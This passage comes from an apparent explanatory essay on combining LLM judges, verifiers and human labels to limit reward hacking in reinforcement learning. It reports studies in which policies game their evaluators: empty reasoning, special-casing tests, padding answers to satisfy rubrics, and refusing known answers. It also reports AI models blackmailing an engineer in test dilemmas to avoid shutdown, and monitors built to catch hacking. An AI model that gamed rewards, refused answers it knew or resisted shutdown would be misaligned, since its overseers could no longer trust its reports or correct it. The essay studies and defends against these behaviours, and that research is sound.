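Rentschler and Roberts then replaced the single evaluator with a panel of four: the policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward was the average of their four log-probabilities. One very low probability pulls this average down more than it would an ordinary mean. If three evaluators give an answer a probability of 1 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the mean probability is still 0.75, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of only 0.32. A low probability from one evaluator could therefore have been enough to discourage empty reasoning.

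The panel's reward rose more smoothly than the single evaluator's, but accuracy eventually collapsed in the same way. The policy had again learned to produce empty reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted. The panel was fairly weak, since all four evaluators were small and one was the policy itself. Still, it is hard to attribute the result to a shared developer or fine-tuning run, because three of the four came from other companies.

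Giving the evaluator a few known answers worked much better than adding three more evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts gave it the true answer for 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. They suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's standard of correctness. It may also be that empty reasoning no longer earns reward on those problems, and the policy has no information about which problems they are.

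### Twelve verdicts and a lost category

Training can also amplify the opposite error, in which judges reject good answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two policies, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer earned 0 and "I don't know" earned 0.5. With lenient judges, the policies learned to answer every question, so Yue and Vance made the judges stricter. In the main tests, the judges accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

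Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 former states on a test list, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. After 120 training steps with a strict Qwen3.5-9B judge, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of them, even though none of those questions had appeared in training. It still named the capitals of almost all present-day countries. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right, so it had not forgotten them.

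The cause was a handful of verdicts. Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama had answered twelve of these correctly before training, but the judge rejected eleven of those answers. To test the effect, Yue and Vance built an artificial grader that accepted about as many answers as the answer key, and set its verdicts on the twelve answers by hand. Llama refused to answer 5% of the test list's questions about former-state capitals when the grader accepted all twelve, and 90% when it rejected them all.

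They also trained with a majority vote of five judges from different developers, made equally strict. For each policy, the table shows the share of former-state capitals that it knew before training but refused to name afterward.

| Source of the reward | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge, without the answers | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B judge, shown the answers | 0% | 0% |
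| The policy's own vote before training | 9% | 11% |
| Answer key with random rejections added | 19% | 50% |
| Four strict judges, each used alone | 53–82% | 89–98% |
| Majority of the five strict judges | 85% | 95% |

By the usual measure, the majority vote separated right answers from wrong ones more reliably than any of its members did, for both policies. Yet it rejected eleven of the twelve crucial answers for Qwen and ten for Llama, because most of the judges rejected the same ones. Overall, when one judge rejected a correct answer to one of these questions, at least two of three others also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

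Strictness explains only part of the loss. In the row with random rejections, policies abstained about as often as those trained with the strict judges but lost much less of the category. A majority vote can also be more lenient than a single judge without rewarding more wrong answers. Yue and Vance compared a looser panel with single judges at a moderately strict setting, where both rewarded the same number of wrong answers. They calculated that the panel would have rejected only two of the twelve answers for Qwen and four for Llama, compared with four to eight for the single judges. That panel might have saved much of the category, but they didn't train with it.

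The policies also went further than their judges. Depending on the judge, Llama refused 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that the same judge would have accepted, so a partial tendency to reject one kind of answer became close to a rule. The loss did not show up in total accuracy or the overall rate of "I don't know", because policies trained with strict judges refused about as many known answers as those trained with random rejections, though they refused different ones.

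Errors without a pattern spread much less. When one judge rewarded a wrong answer that other judges rejected, the policy mostly memorised the answer for that question, and only 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. This rose to 26% when Yue and Vance also counted errors that judges shared, and was 67% for a grader built to reward long wrong answers. A policy can apply a preference for long answers to any question, but it can use a single wrong fact only when the same question comes up again. Shared errors may therefore be doubly harmful, because they survive averaging and are more likely to follow patterns that a policy can generalise.

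The policy's own vote did surprisingly well for a method that used neither labels nor a judge. Before training, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, they treated that answer as correct, and otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". Averaged over two policies and three sets of questions, this came within 0.2 points of using the answer key, on a 100-point scale. In one of the six combinations it was 3.4 points worse, because Qwen's samples often agreed on a wrong answer. A stricter threshold fixed this, but choosing it required some labelled questions.

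An answer key can cause the same problem as a judge. On one set of questions, the key rejected more than a third of the correct answers because their wording differed from the reference. Four of the six Qwen policies trained on it ended up saying "I don't know" to everything. A shared blind spot is also not inevitable, since some judges did no harm. The much stronger Sonnet judge preserved the whole category without seeing any answers.

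### Keeping the policy close to its starting point

The standard reply to this objection is that developers limit the policy's search with a penalty, usually one proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D, which measures how far the policy has moved. D is the average, over responses written by the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one.

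The search bound has a close equivalent here. A standard result, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, says that t times the new policy's average error is at most D plus the logarithm of the old policy's average of e^(tz). With light-tailed errors, the same steps as before then give

expected overstatement ≤ √(2vD)

D replaces log K in the bound. According to a formula in *Helping or Herding?*, choosing the best of 1,000 responses moves a policy by at most 5.9 units. In Wang's experiments, which had no KL penalty, policies had moved by about 5 to 16 units once hacking was under way. At 15 units, the bound for nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 and a variance of 1 is 3.7, the same as for a single judge choosing from 1,000 responses. Limiting D to 5 would lower the nine judges' bound to 2.1.

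In the example at the start of this section, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.25 would reduce the share of responses with the flaw shared by all five evaluators from 69% to about 0.5%. But the penalty holds back real improvements just as much. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, shows that the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs under the best policy depends only on their original probabilities and the difference in their rewards. A point of reward therefore has the same effect whether it comes from an evaluator's error or from real quality.

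*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) adds that staying close to the starting policy limits only how much hacking increases. The final rate is low only if the starting policy rarely hacks.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compared the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the gradient, which measures how steeply the reward changes as the policy's parameters change. The idea is that hacks often sit on narrower peaks in the reward than real improvements do. The researchers trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, rewarding it with either a small LLM judge's score or a mechanical check of the answer and its format. The table shows the policy's accuracy on new problems.

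| Limit on the policy | LLM judge | Mechanical check |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| None | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 67.8% | 75.7% |

Without a limit, training with the judge destroyed almost all of the policy's ability, even though the judge had access to the correct answers. Both penalties prevented the collapse. The KL penalty did more harm in another test with a mechanical check, where it lowered a smaller policy's accuracy from 52% to 44%. Such losses help explain why some developers have dropped the KL penalty for tasks with mechanical checks.

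Neither penalty specifically targets shared errors. The gradient penalty discourages narrow peaks, but its inventors acknowledge that it could lead a policy into broad regions where the reward is wrong. A preference for longer answers that all judges share might well create such a region, since the score probably rises gradually with length.

Yue and Vance's policies lost a whole category of answers even though a KL penalty was applied throughout training. The penalty did protect the policies' knowledge, and accuracy fell by half in two runs without it. But it limits only how far a policy moves on average, so a policy can still change its behaviour completely on a small group of questions. The questions about former-state capitals made up only 2% of the training set.

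### Updating the evaluators during training

Developers can also change the evaluators as the policy changes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as a way to keep an evaluator reliable on the responses the policy currently writes.

In one version, described in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a separate language model checks responses from the training run for emerging forms of reward hacking and describes them as behaviours to penalise. A judge then checks later responses for those behaviours, and the system drops penalties that the policy no longer triggers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead gives the reward model access to the policy's internal states, which differed when the policy was exploiting the reward. In one of the paper's examples, a reward model had learned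 to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

Both methods change the target before the policy can exploit it for long, which a fixed panel can't do. Whether they remove shared errors depends on where the corrections come from. A language model that also favors long, confident answers is unlikely to flag them as a trick. The survey warns that adaptation isn't enough if the policy and the evaluator settle on a less visible form of hacking, and cites evidence that evaluators still need human preference data from outside the loop. In Rentschler and Roberts' first version, an extreme case, the evaluator was the policy itself and changed with every update, but accuracy still collapsed.

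A repaired reward can also fail later. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained new policies on repaired rewards for more steps than the repair had used. Most of the rewards still worked, but in a simulated glucose-monitoring task the policy's performance got worse. The paper recommends training new policies for only as long as the repair ran. That makes sense if a repair removes only the errors a policy reaches within that amount of training.

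### What a delay is worth

Panels do slow reward hacking, and for some uses that is enough. In *Helping or Herding?*, panels worked well with the KL penalty and reached higher quality for the same amount of movement from the starting model. Coste and colleagues also found that panels and the penalty worked well together. In tests with real judges, Afrin and Shihab found less score inflation with five judges than with one. A developer who only picks the best of a few dozen responses, or trains briefly, may never encounter the errors that the whole panel shares.

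The delay is less useful if nobody knows when it ends. Rentschler and Roberts point out that stopping early would have avoided the collapse in their experiments. But the panel's reward was still rising at that point, and they could tell when to stop only because they had the correct answers to the mathematics problems.

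## The proposal to combine different kinds of signal and keep some in reserve

Rentschler and Roberts could tell that their panel had failed because they had the correct answers, and an answer key works differently from a language model. This suggests a reply to both objections. If language models make the same mistakes because they resemble each other, developers could seek independence by using evaluators that work by different mechanisms, as wind turbines and solar panels do. They could also keep some evaluators out of training and use them to check the results.

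### What each kind of signal measures and misses

| Signal | What it measures | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Whether the output passes a fixed check | Passes code written only for the tested cases, and rejects correct answers in an unexpected form |
| Human labels | Which response people prefer or believe to be correct | Miss errors that take time or expertise to find |
| Rubric-based judge | Whether the response meets each criterion on a list | Gives credit for criteria that are only partly met, and ignores whatever the list leaves out |
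| Preference-trained reward model | How likely people are to prefer the response | Rewards surface features, such as length, that were common in preferred responses |

A programming task shows how one evaluator can fail where another succeeds. Suppose a policy has to write a function that sorts lists, and the unit tests try it on three lists. The policy can pass by storing the three expected answers and returning them, which is known as special-casing. The tests check only the function's output, so they can't detect this, but a judge reading the code would probably notice it. A judge may in turn miss that a function crashes on an empty list, which a test with an empty list would expose. The tests also don't measure whether the policy's explanation is clear or its tone polite.

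The two failures aren't fully independent, because long, complicated programs are harder to test and to read. Still, tests and readers fail for largely unrelated reasons.

Rubric-based judges and reward models have more in common than the table suggests, since both are usually language models. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested both types for up to 12 biases and found that even strong examples of each, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Skywork-Reward-V2, were highly susceptible to several. A developer who already has a rubric-based judge would therefore probably get a less independent signal by adding a reward model than by adding a unit test.

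### Failures that come from the method

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that some failures come from a method of judging rather than from a particular model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions. The training judge, either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, marked each response against a rubric. A reference panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the same responses against the same rubrics.

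The researchers collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit for a criterion that the policy had not met at the previous check, but all three reference judges found that the response did not meet it. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some, for instance by giving a drug's dose but not its maximum duration. In 35%, the judge inferred something that the response never stated. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related but different claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

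Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect limits of rubric marking itself. But OpenAI made both training judges, so their shared origin could also explain why the errors are similar.

A second comparison avoids that problem by using the same judges with and without the rubric. The researchers asked the three reference judges to compare the policy trained on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B against the original model. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the trained policy's responses 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower overall.

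The rubrics seem to be the reason. About 90% of their weight rewarded a response for containing something, and less than 9% depended on whether its claims were true or whether it left out what it should. A rubric writer can easily list the facts a good answer should mention but can hardly list every way an answer can mislead. During training, the policy met more of the criteria that rewarded including something (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of those about truth or omission.

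The same models can therefore provide two quite different signals, depending on what a developer asks them. This may be an easy way to add variety, though it can't correct factual errors that the models make in answering both questions.

### Training on mixed signals

Few experiments seem to compare a mixture of signals with single signals. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) reports one that tests HERO, a method that anchors a reward model's scores to the verdicts of a mechanical check. On tasks whose answers are hard to check mechanically, the policy trained with HERO scored 56.5. Policies trained with a single model-based verifier scored 54.0 (a specialised 1.5-billion-parameter model) and 54.5 (the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct).

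The gain is only about two points, some of which could be variation between training runs. The method of combining the signals seems to matter more than the decision to combine them, because adding the mechanical and reward-model scores with fixed weights performed poorly. Rentschler and Roberts found a larger effect in their experiment, where a few known answers helped far more than a panel did.

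There is also evidence that variety in the training material helps. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where an AI could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas, selected by an LLM judge. This reduced misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. Selecting the examples with a preference-trained reward model worked even less well.

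Training on examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens (word fragments) reduced it to about 1%. A set of only 3 million tokens, consisting of conversations in which Claude advised a person facing a dilemma, did equally well even though it was much less like the test. The model trained on those conversations also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour.

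Training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about AIs behaving well also helped, reducing the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. In another, the researchers gave the model more varied instructions and descriptions of tools it didn't need, and its behaviour on the dilemmas improved faster. Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains from these different types of training added up.

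These experiments varied what the models learned from, not which evaluators scored them, so their support for mixing reward signals is only by analogy. The researchers also say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack in training environments that encourage it.

### Adding scores or requiring a pass

Different kinds of signal are harder to combine than the scores of several similar judges. The table shows the scores that three programs received from unit tests and from a judge, both on a scale of 0 to 10.

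| Response | Tests | Judge | Mean | Minimum | Both at least 7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good all round | 8 | 7 | 7.5 | 7 | Yes |
| Polished but buggy | 6 | 10 | 8 | 6 | No |
| Excellent, but in a format the tests reject | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2 | No |

The mean ranks the buggy program first, because three extra points from the judge more than make up for two lost on the tests. Any weighted sum lets a gain on one score offset a loss on another, and the weights only determine how large the gain must be. The minimum and the required pass both favour the program that is good all round. But all three rules undervalue the excellent program, the minimum most severely.

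Requiring a response to pass every signal means rejecting any good response that even one signal rejects, so the combination makes at least as many false rejections as any signal alone. Four signals that each wrongly reject 10% of good responses, independently of each other, would together reject 34%. A policy trained with such rejections can learn to avoid a whole category of answers, as Yue and Vance's policies did with the capitals of former states. On hard tasks, if every response to a prompt fails, they all get the same score, and an algorithm that learns by comparing them can't learn anything from that prompt.

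Wang and colleagues' experiments with planted flaws show how badly adding signals together can go wrong. The reward still included the judge's ordinary score, but the policy gave up some of it to get the bonus for the planted flaw. After training on health questions with a bonus for self-praise, the policy scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

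Adding signals together is less risky when one of them has a small weight. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes an experiment on mathematics problems that adds a judge's preference to a reward for correctness and format. The preference is measured in standard deviations within a group of 16 responses and has a weight of 0.1. Two of 16 numbers can differ by at most about 5.7 standard deviations, so the judge can shift the comparison between two responses by at most 0.57. If a correct answer earns a full point, the judge cannot lift a wrong answer above a correct one in the same format, and only ranks answers that are equally correct.

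Without that kind of scaling, a sum can have weights that nobody chose. *AutoRule* (2025) adds the share of rules that a response satisfies (between 0 and 1) to a reward model's score. If the reward model's scores for different responses are several points apart, the rules have little influence in such a sum.

Developers can also use the signals one after the other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes running the tests first and then asking a judge about style, explanation or safety. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 began training with mechanical checks of correctness and later used preference-based training to improve the model's language. Later training can damage what the model learned earlier, so it makes sense to repeat the mechanical checks at the end.

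### Evaluators kept out of training

An evaluator that never contributes to the reward can still be useful, because comparing its scores with the training judge's can reveal overrating. Training favours responses that the training judge overrates, but it doesn't directly favour those that only another judge overrates. Suppose the two judges' errors are normally distributed with equal variance, have a correlation of ρ and don't depend on true quality. If the training judge overrates the selected responses by x on average, the other judge overrates them by ρx on average. At the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured, if the training judge overrates the responses by 3 points, the held-out judge overrates them by about 1.2, which leaves a gap of about 1.8 points between their scores.

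The warning shrinks as the judges share more of their errors, and disappears if they share all of them. Yue and Vance's results suggest that real training may also favour shared errors more than this calculation assumes.

Mahmoud and colleagues used their reference panel in this way. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit and calculated the share that all three reference judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Because the measure counts only unanimous rejections, it probably understates the problem, although the reference judges could also all make the same mistake.

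Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *Rubric Dropout* how useful such a check can be. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade Qwen's responses to separate test questions every 20 steps. On scientific questions, Sonnet's score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600, so stopping at the peak would have avoided a loss of about 21 points. On medical questions, Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same responses kept rising to 72%.

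A constant bias in Sonnet can't explain the decline, because it would shift the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Sonnet's errors could have changed along with the policy's style. They kept Sonnet out of training mainly because it cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. Periodic checks cost much less than scoring every training response, so a developer can afford a better evaluator for them.

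They also tried to make the training reward harder to exploit by ignoring a random part of each rubric at every step. On scientific questions, ignoring about half of the criteria raised Sonnet's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. The best scores during training barely changed, and the policy still declined after its peak, though less steeply. Varying the signal delayed the hacking but did not remove the need for a separate check.

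A check works better if it differs in kind from the training signal. Wang and colleagues compared a policy trained with the self-praise bonus to one trained without it. The policy with the bonus did much worse on IFBench, which checks mechanically whether responses follow instructions, but slightly better (10.5 against 8.5) on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favored the habits this policy had picked up.

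Some warning signs don't require a second evaluator. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write responses with the rubric in view, then measured how probable those responses were for the policy without the rubric. As the policy learns to satisfy the rubric unprompted, the probabilities with and without the rubric converge. Within each run, this convergence had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the reference panel's score, and it peaked within 100 steps of when the score did.

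Wang and colleagues tested an LLM agent that looked for hacking by comparing responses and scores from different stages of training. It found the planted flaw in all six runs and placed the start of the hacking an average of 20 steps from the reference point. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms.

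A held-out evaluator also becomes less useful if developers keep adjusting the training until it approves, because they are slowly training against it. Kutasov and colleagues warn of a related problem with their first approach. Training on dilemmas like those in the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on separate automated audits, so the test became less able to reveal problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

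### Human labels as backup

A developer will want to use human checkers, like backup power stations, as little as possible. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how many human labels a judge can save when the aim is to measure a model's average score. They assumed that human labels are correct but expensive, and that the judge's verdicts are cheap but possibly biased.

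The standard method collects the judge's verdicts on a large number of responses and true labels on a small random sample. It then corrects the judge's average by the mean difference between truth and verdict in that sample:

estimate = judge's average + average of (truth − verdict)

A refined version weights the judge's verdicts by how informative they are. If r is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth, even unlimited verdicts can multiply the effective number of true labels by at most 1/(1 − r²). Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method does better when the verdicts are simply right or wrong and the sample is random.

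They also prove that r² is at most one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model. In that case, the judge can reduce the number of labels needed by at most half.

For example, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge is also right about 900 of those 1,000 answers. In a favourable case, the judge flags all 100 of the model's mistakes, along with 100 correct answers. Telling the two groups apart requires true labels. Here r² is 0.44, so each true label combined with the judge's verdicts is worth at most 1.8 labels used without a judge.

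Without any true labels, a judge can rank two models in the wrong order when both are more accurate than it is. For example, suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right plus 10 more. The judge marks each extra correct answer as wrong, so it scores A at 95 and B at 90.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the possible savings on two standard tests, MMLU and MT-Bench. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the savings exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The theorem applies to any source of cheap verdicts, including crowdworkers and the majority vote of a panel. A panel's savings can exceed a factor of two only if its combined verdict is more accurate than the model under test. If the panel makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to a factor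 of four. Verifiers can do much better, because checking an answer is sometimes far easier than finding it.

The theorem is about measuring a model's average quality. It doesn't limit how much a policy can learn from a judge, and it doesn't identify which responses people should check. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) addresses the second problem with a rule for deciding which of a judge's verdicts to trust.

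The method starts with about 500 comparisons that people have already judged. The judge gives a verdict and a confidence level for each one. The developer first considers only the most confident verdicts, then gradually lowers the confidence threshold. At each step, the developer calculates how often the included verdicts disagree with people, along with an upper limit on the true rate that allows for the small sample. The developer keeps the last threshold before this limit exceeds the tolerated rate. If people disagree with 20 of 200 verdicts, for instance, the observed rate is 10% but the upper limit at 90% confidence is about 13%. That threshold would be acceptable for a tolerance of 15% but not for one of 12%.

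Jung and colleagues estimated the judge's confidence by prompting it several times, each time with different examples of human preferences, and averaging the probabilities. To save money, they started with a small model and passed low-confidence cases to stronger ones. If confidence was still too low with the strongest model, the case received no verdict, and a developer could send it to people.

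On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, they aimed for 85% agreement with people and reached it in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. The judges covered 63% of the comparisons and left the rest to people. GPT-4 agreed with people only about 78% of the time when it judged every comparison. The cases left over were also harder for people, whose agreement with the majority verdict averaged 82% on them and 90% on the rest. This rule would therefore send human checkers the cases they judge least reliably.

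The guarantee holds only if the new cases resemble the 500 used to set the threshold. The method still worked when Jung and colleagues set the threshold on responses from some models and tested it on responses from others, but none of those models had been trained to exploit the judge. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* notes that greater confidence doesn't always mean less disagreement with people, and proposes training a separate model to estimate confidence. Dorner and colleagues point out that excluding uncertain cases can distort a comparison between models if the judge is more often unsure about one of them.

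A judge's confident errors are the larger problem, because the rule never passes them on. RaRE's drop rule has a similar weakness, because it responds only to disagreement between judges. Developers therefore also need to check a random sample of confident verdicts. If 2% of those verdicts are wrong, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of containing at least one error, although finding a pattern in the errors would take a much larger sample.

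### Objections to mixing signals

Mechanical checks offer the most independence, but few tasks have them. Even in mathematics, a simple rule can fail to recognise a correct answer in an unusual form. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared training with rule-based and model-based verifiers. The choice made little difference when most answers were numbers, but a strong model-based verifier mattered a great deal when answers were harder to check. So for the tasks that most need a second kind of signal, language models are often the only source of automatic signals.

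Human labels are not fully independent of those models either. Reward models can inherit a preference for long answers from the same people who might later check them. The overlap is partial. In Soumik's test, for example, people favoured markdown much less than most of the judges did. But Jung and colleagues' method treats agreement with people as success, so it can't detect a mistake that people and judges share.

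Finally, a policy can exploit each added signal. Wang and colleagues tested eight combinations of dataset and planted bonus, and the policy learned to exploit the bonus in six. How soon it did so depended on whether the rewarded feature tended to appear in good responses early in training. They measured this with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in good responses than in others.

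| Feature rewarded on the instruction-following dataset | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| A particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

This makes extra signals harder to choose, because a feature that often accompanies good work seems sensible to reward. If the pattern holds more widely, policies will exploit such features first. In a weighted sum, each added signal gives the policy another way to gain reward without doing better work. Requiring the policy to pass every signal at once avoids this, but each added signal will wrongly reject some good work.

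## Average error or simultaneous failure

Some developers combine evaluators to get scores that are more accurate on average, and they can accept some shared error as long as the panel removes part of the noise. Others want to keep any single weakness from deciding what a model learns, so they care most about cases where every evaluator is wrong in the same direction. Energy planners have the second kind of problem, because rare periods when wind and sun are both weak determine how much storage Europe needs.

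The correlations between pairs of evaluators determine how much averaging reduces the variance of the error, but not how often the whole panel fails.

### Two panels with the same correlations

Suppose three evaluators decide whether answers are acceptable, and each is wrong on 20 of 100 answers. Any two of them are both wrong on 8 answers, compared with 4 if their errors were independent. The correlation between errors is (0.08 − 0.2²)/(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.25 for every pair. Two very different panels fit this description.

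| Answers out of 100 | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| All three evaluators right | 64 | 56 |
| One wrong | 12 | 36 |
| Two wrong | 24 | 0 |
| All three wrong | 0 | 8 |

If a wrong verdict counts as an error of 1 and a right one as 0, the average of the three errors has the same mean and the same variance in both panels. A majority vote is wrong on 24 answers in Panel A, which is worse than using one evaluator, but on only 8 in Panel B.

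The ranking reverses if the developer accepts unanimous verdicts and sends the other answers to people. The evaluators in each panel disagree on 36 answers, so the human workload is the same. If the people make no mistakes, Panel A produces no errors, while Panel B still makes 8. A developer who knew only the error rates, the correlations and how often the evaluators disagreed could not tell which panel they had.

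### How often every model fails

When every member of a panel is wrong, no rule that picks one member's answer can be right. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses this fact to set a ceiling on the accuracy of majority votes and of routers, which choose one model to answer each question. If all the models are wrong together on a share β of the questions, that ceiling is 1 − β. Chen also proves that pairwise correlations can't determine β when there are three or more models.

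Chen measured β for 67 language models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 330 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500, all 67 models failed on the same 17 (5.2%). A perfect router could therefore have solved 94.8% of the problems, compared with 83.6% for the best single model. Chen also fitted two statistical models to the pairwise correlations. They predicted that all 67 language models would fail on only 2.1% and 2.3% of the problems.

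With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3.0% to 8.1%. Some of the 17 may be grading errors, since the best score was only 83.6% on a test where leading models had passed 90% by early 2025.

The predictions were accurate for pairs of models and became less accurate as Chen added more. Chen's explanation is that all the models fail on some of the same questions and fail independently on the rest. Suppose that every model fails on the same 5% of questions and that each fails on 20% of the others. Two models then both fail on 8.8% of all questions, and ten models all fail on 5.0%. Adding more models can't bring the rate below 5%.

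Multiple choice can hide simultaneous failure, because when dozens of models guess among four options, at least one is likely to guess right. Chen tested 52 models on 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, and found none that all the models got wrong. When Chen asked 79 of the questions without the answer options, every model failed on the same 10, or 12.7%. Five LLM judges marked these answers, so a few of the 10 could be marking errors that the judges shared.

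Correlation is still a useful guide to average accuracy. Chen compared majority votes among three different models of similar accuracy with votes among three answers from the best single model. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 among the different models and 0.80 among the single model's answers, and the mixed-model votes were 2.7 points more accurate on average. When Chen formed groups of three models without matching their accuracy, the vote was on average about 10 points less accurate than the group's best model.

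It is less clear that variety prevents shared failures. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared sets of models chosen for diversity with other equally capable sets. Models in the diverse sets gave the same wrong answer slightly less often, but the difference could have been due to chance.

### Unanimous but wrong

Kohli's nine judges, which were equivalent to about two independent ones, were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items in the main dataset. If the judges were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. In about half of the mistakes on those 51 items, the judges saw a contradiction between two sentences where most people saw none.

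The judges chose among three labels, so they could all be wrong without agreeing. They were unanimous on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts (about 29) were wrong. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. On the other 22 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, the judges were split between the two wrong labels, so a developer who checked every disagreement would have found those mistakes.

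Checking every disagreement between the judges would have meant reviewing 681 of the 1,000 items. But the panel was right on 90.9% of the unanimous items, compared with 63.1% of the others. The true error rate on unanimous items may be lower than 9.1%, because the most common human answer counted as correct even where people were closely divided.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers studied the same problem decades earlier. In N-version programming, several programmers or teams write separate programs from one specification, and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. The high cost of writing each program several times limited the method's use. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting with the idea again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write.

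*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random tests. Six programs never failed, and the average program failed on only 0.07% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as would be expected if they had failed independently at the same rates. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

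Some of these failures came from similar mistakes. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 tests and another to fail 37, all of which the first program also failed.

Voting still helped a great deal. On average, single programs failed about 700 times per million tests, and systems that took the majority vote of three programs failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the three-program systems would have failed about once. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini caution in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that these are averages, and that some three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

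The experiment started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson had used a small classroom project, tested the programs too little before accepting them, and ignored the discipline the method requires. In a later experiment by Avizienis and colleagues, six programs had 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

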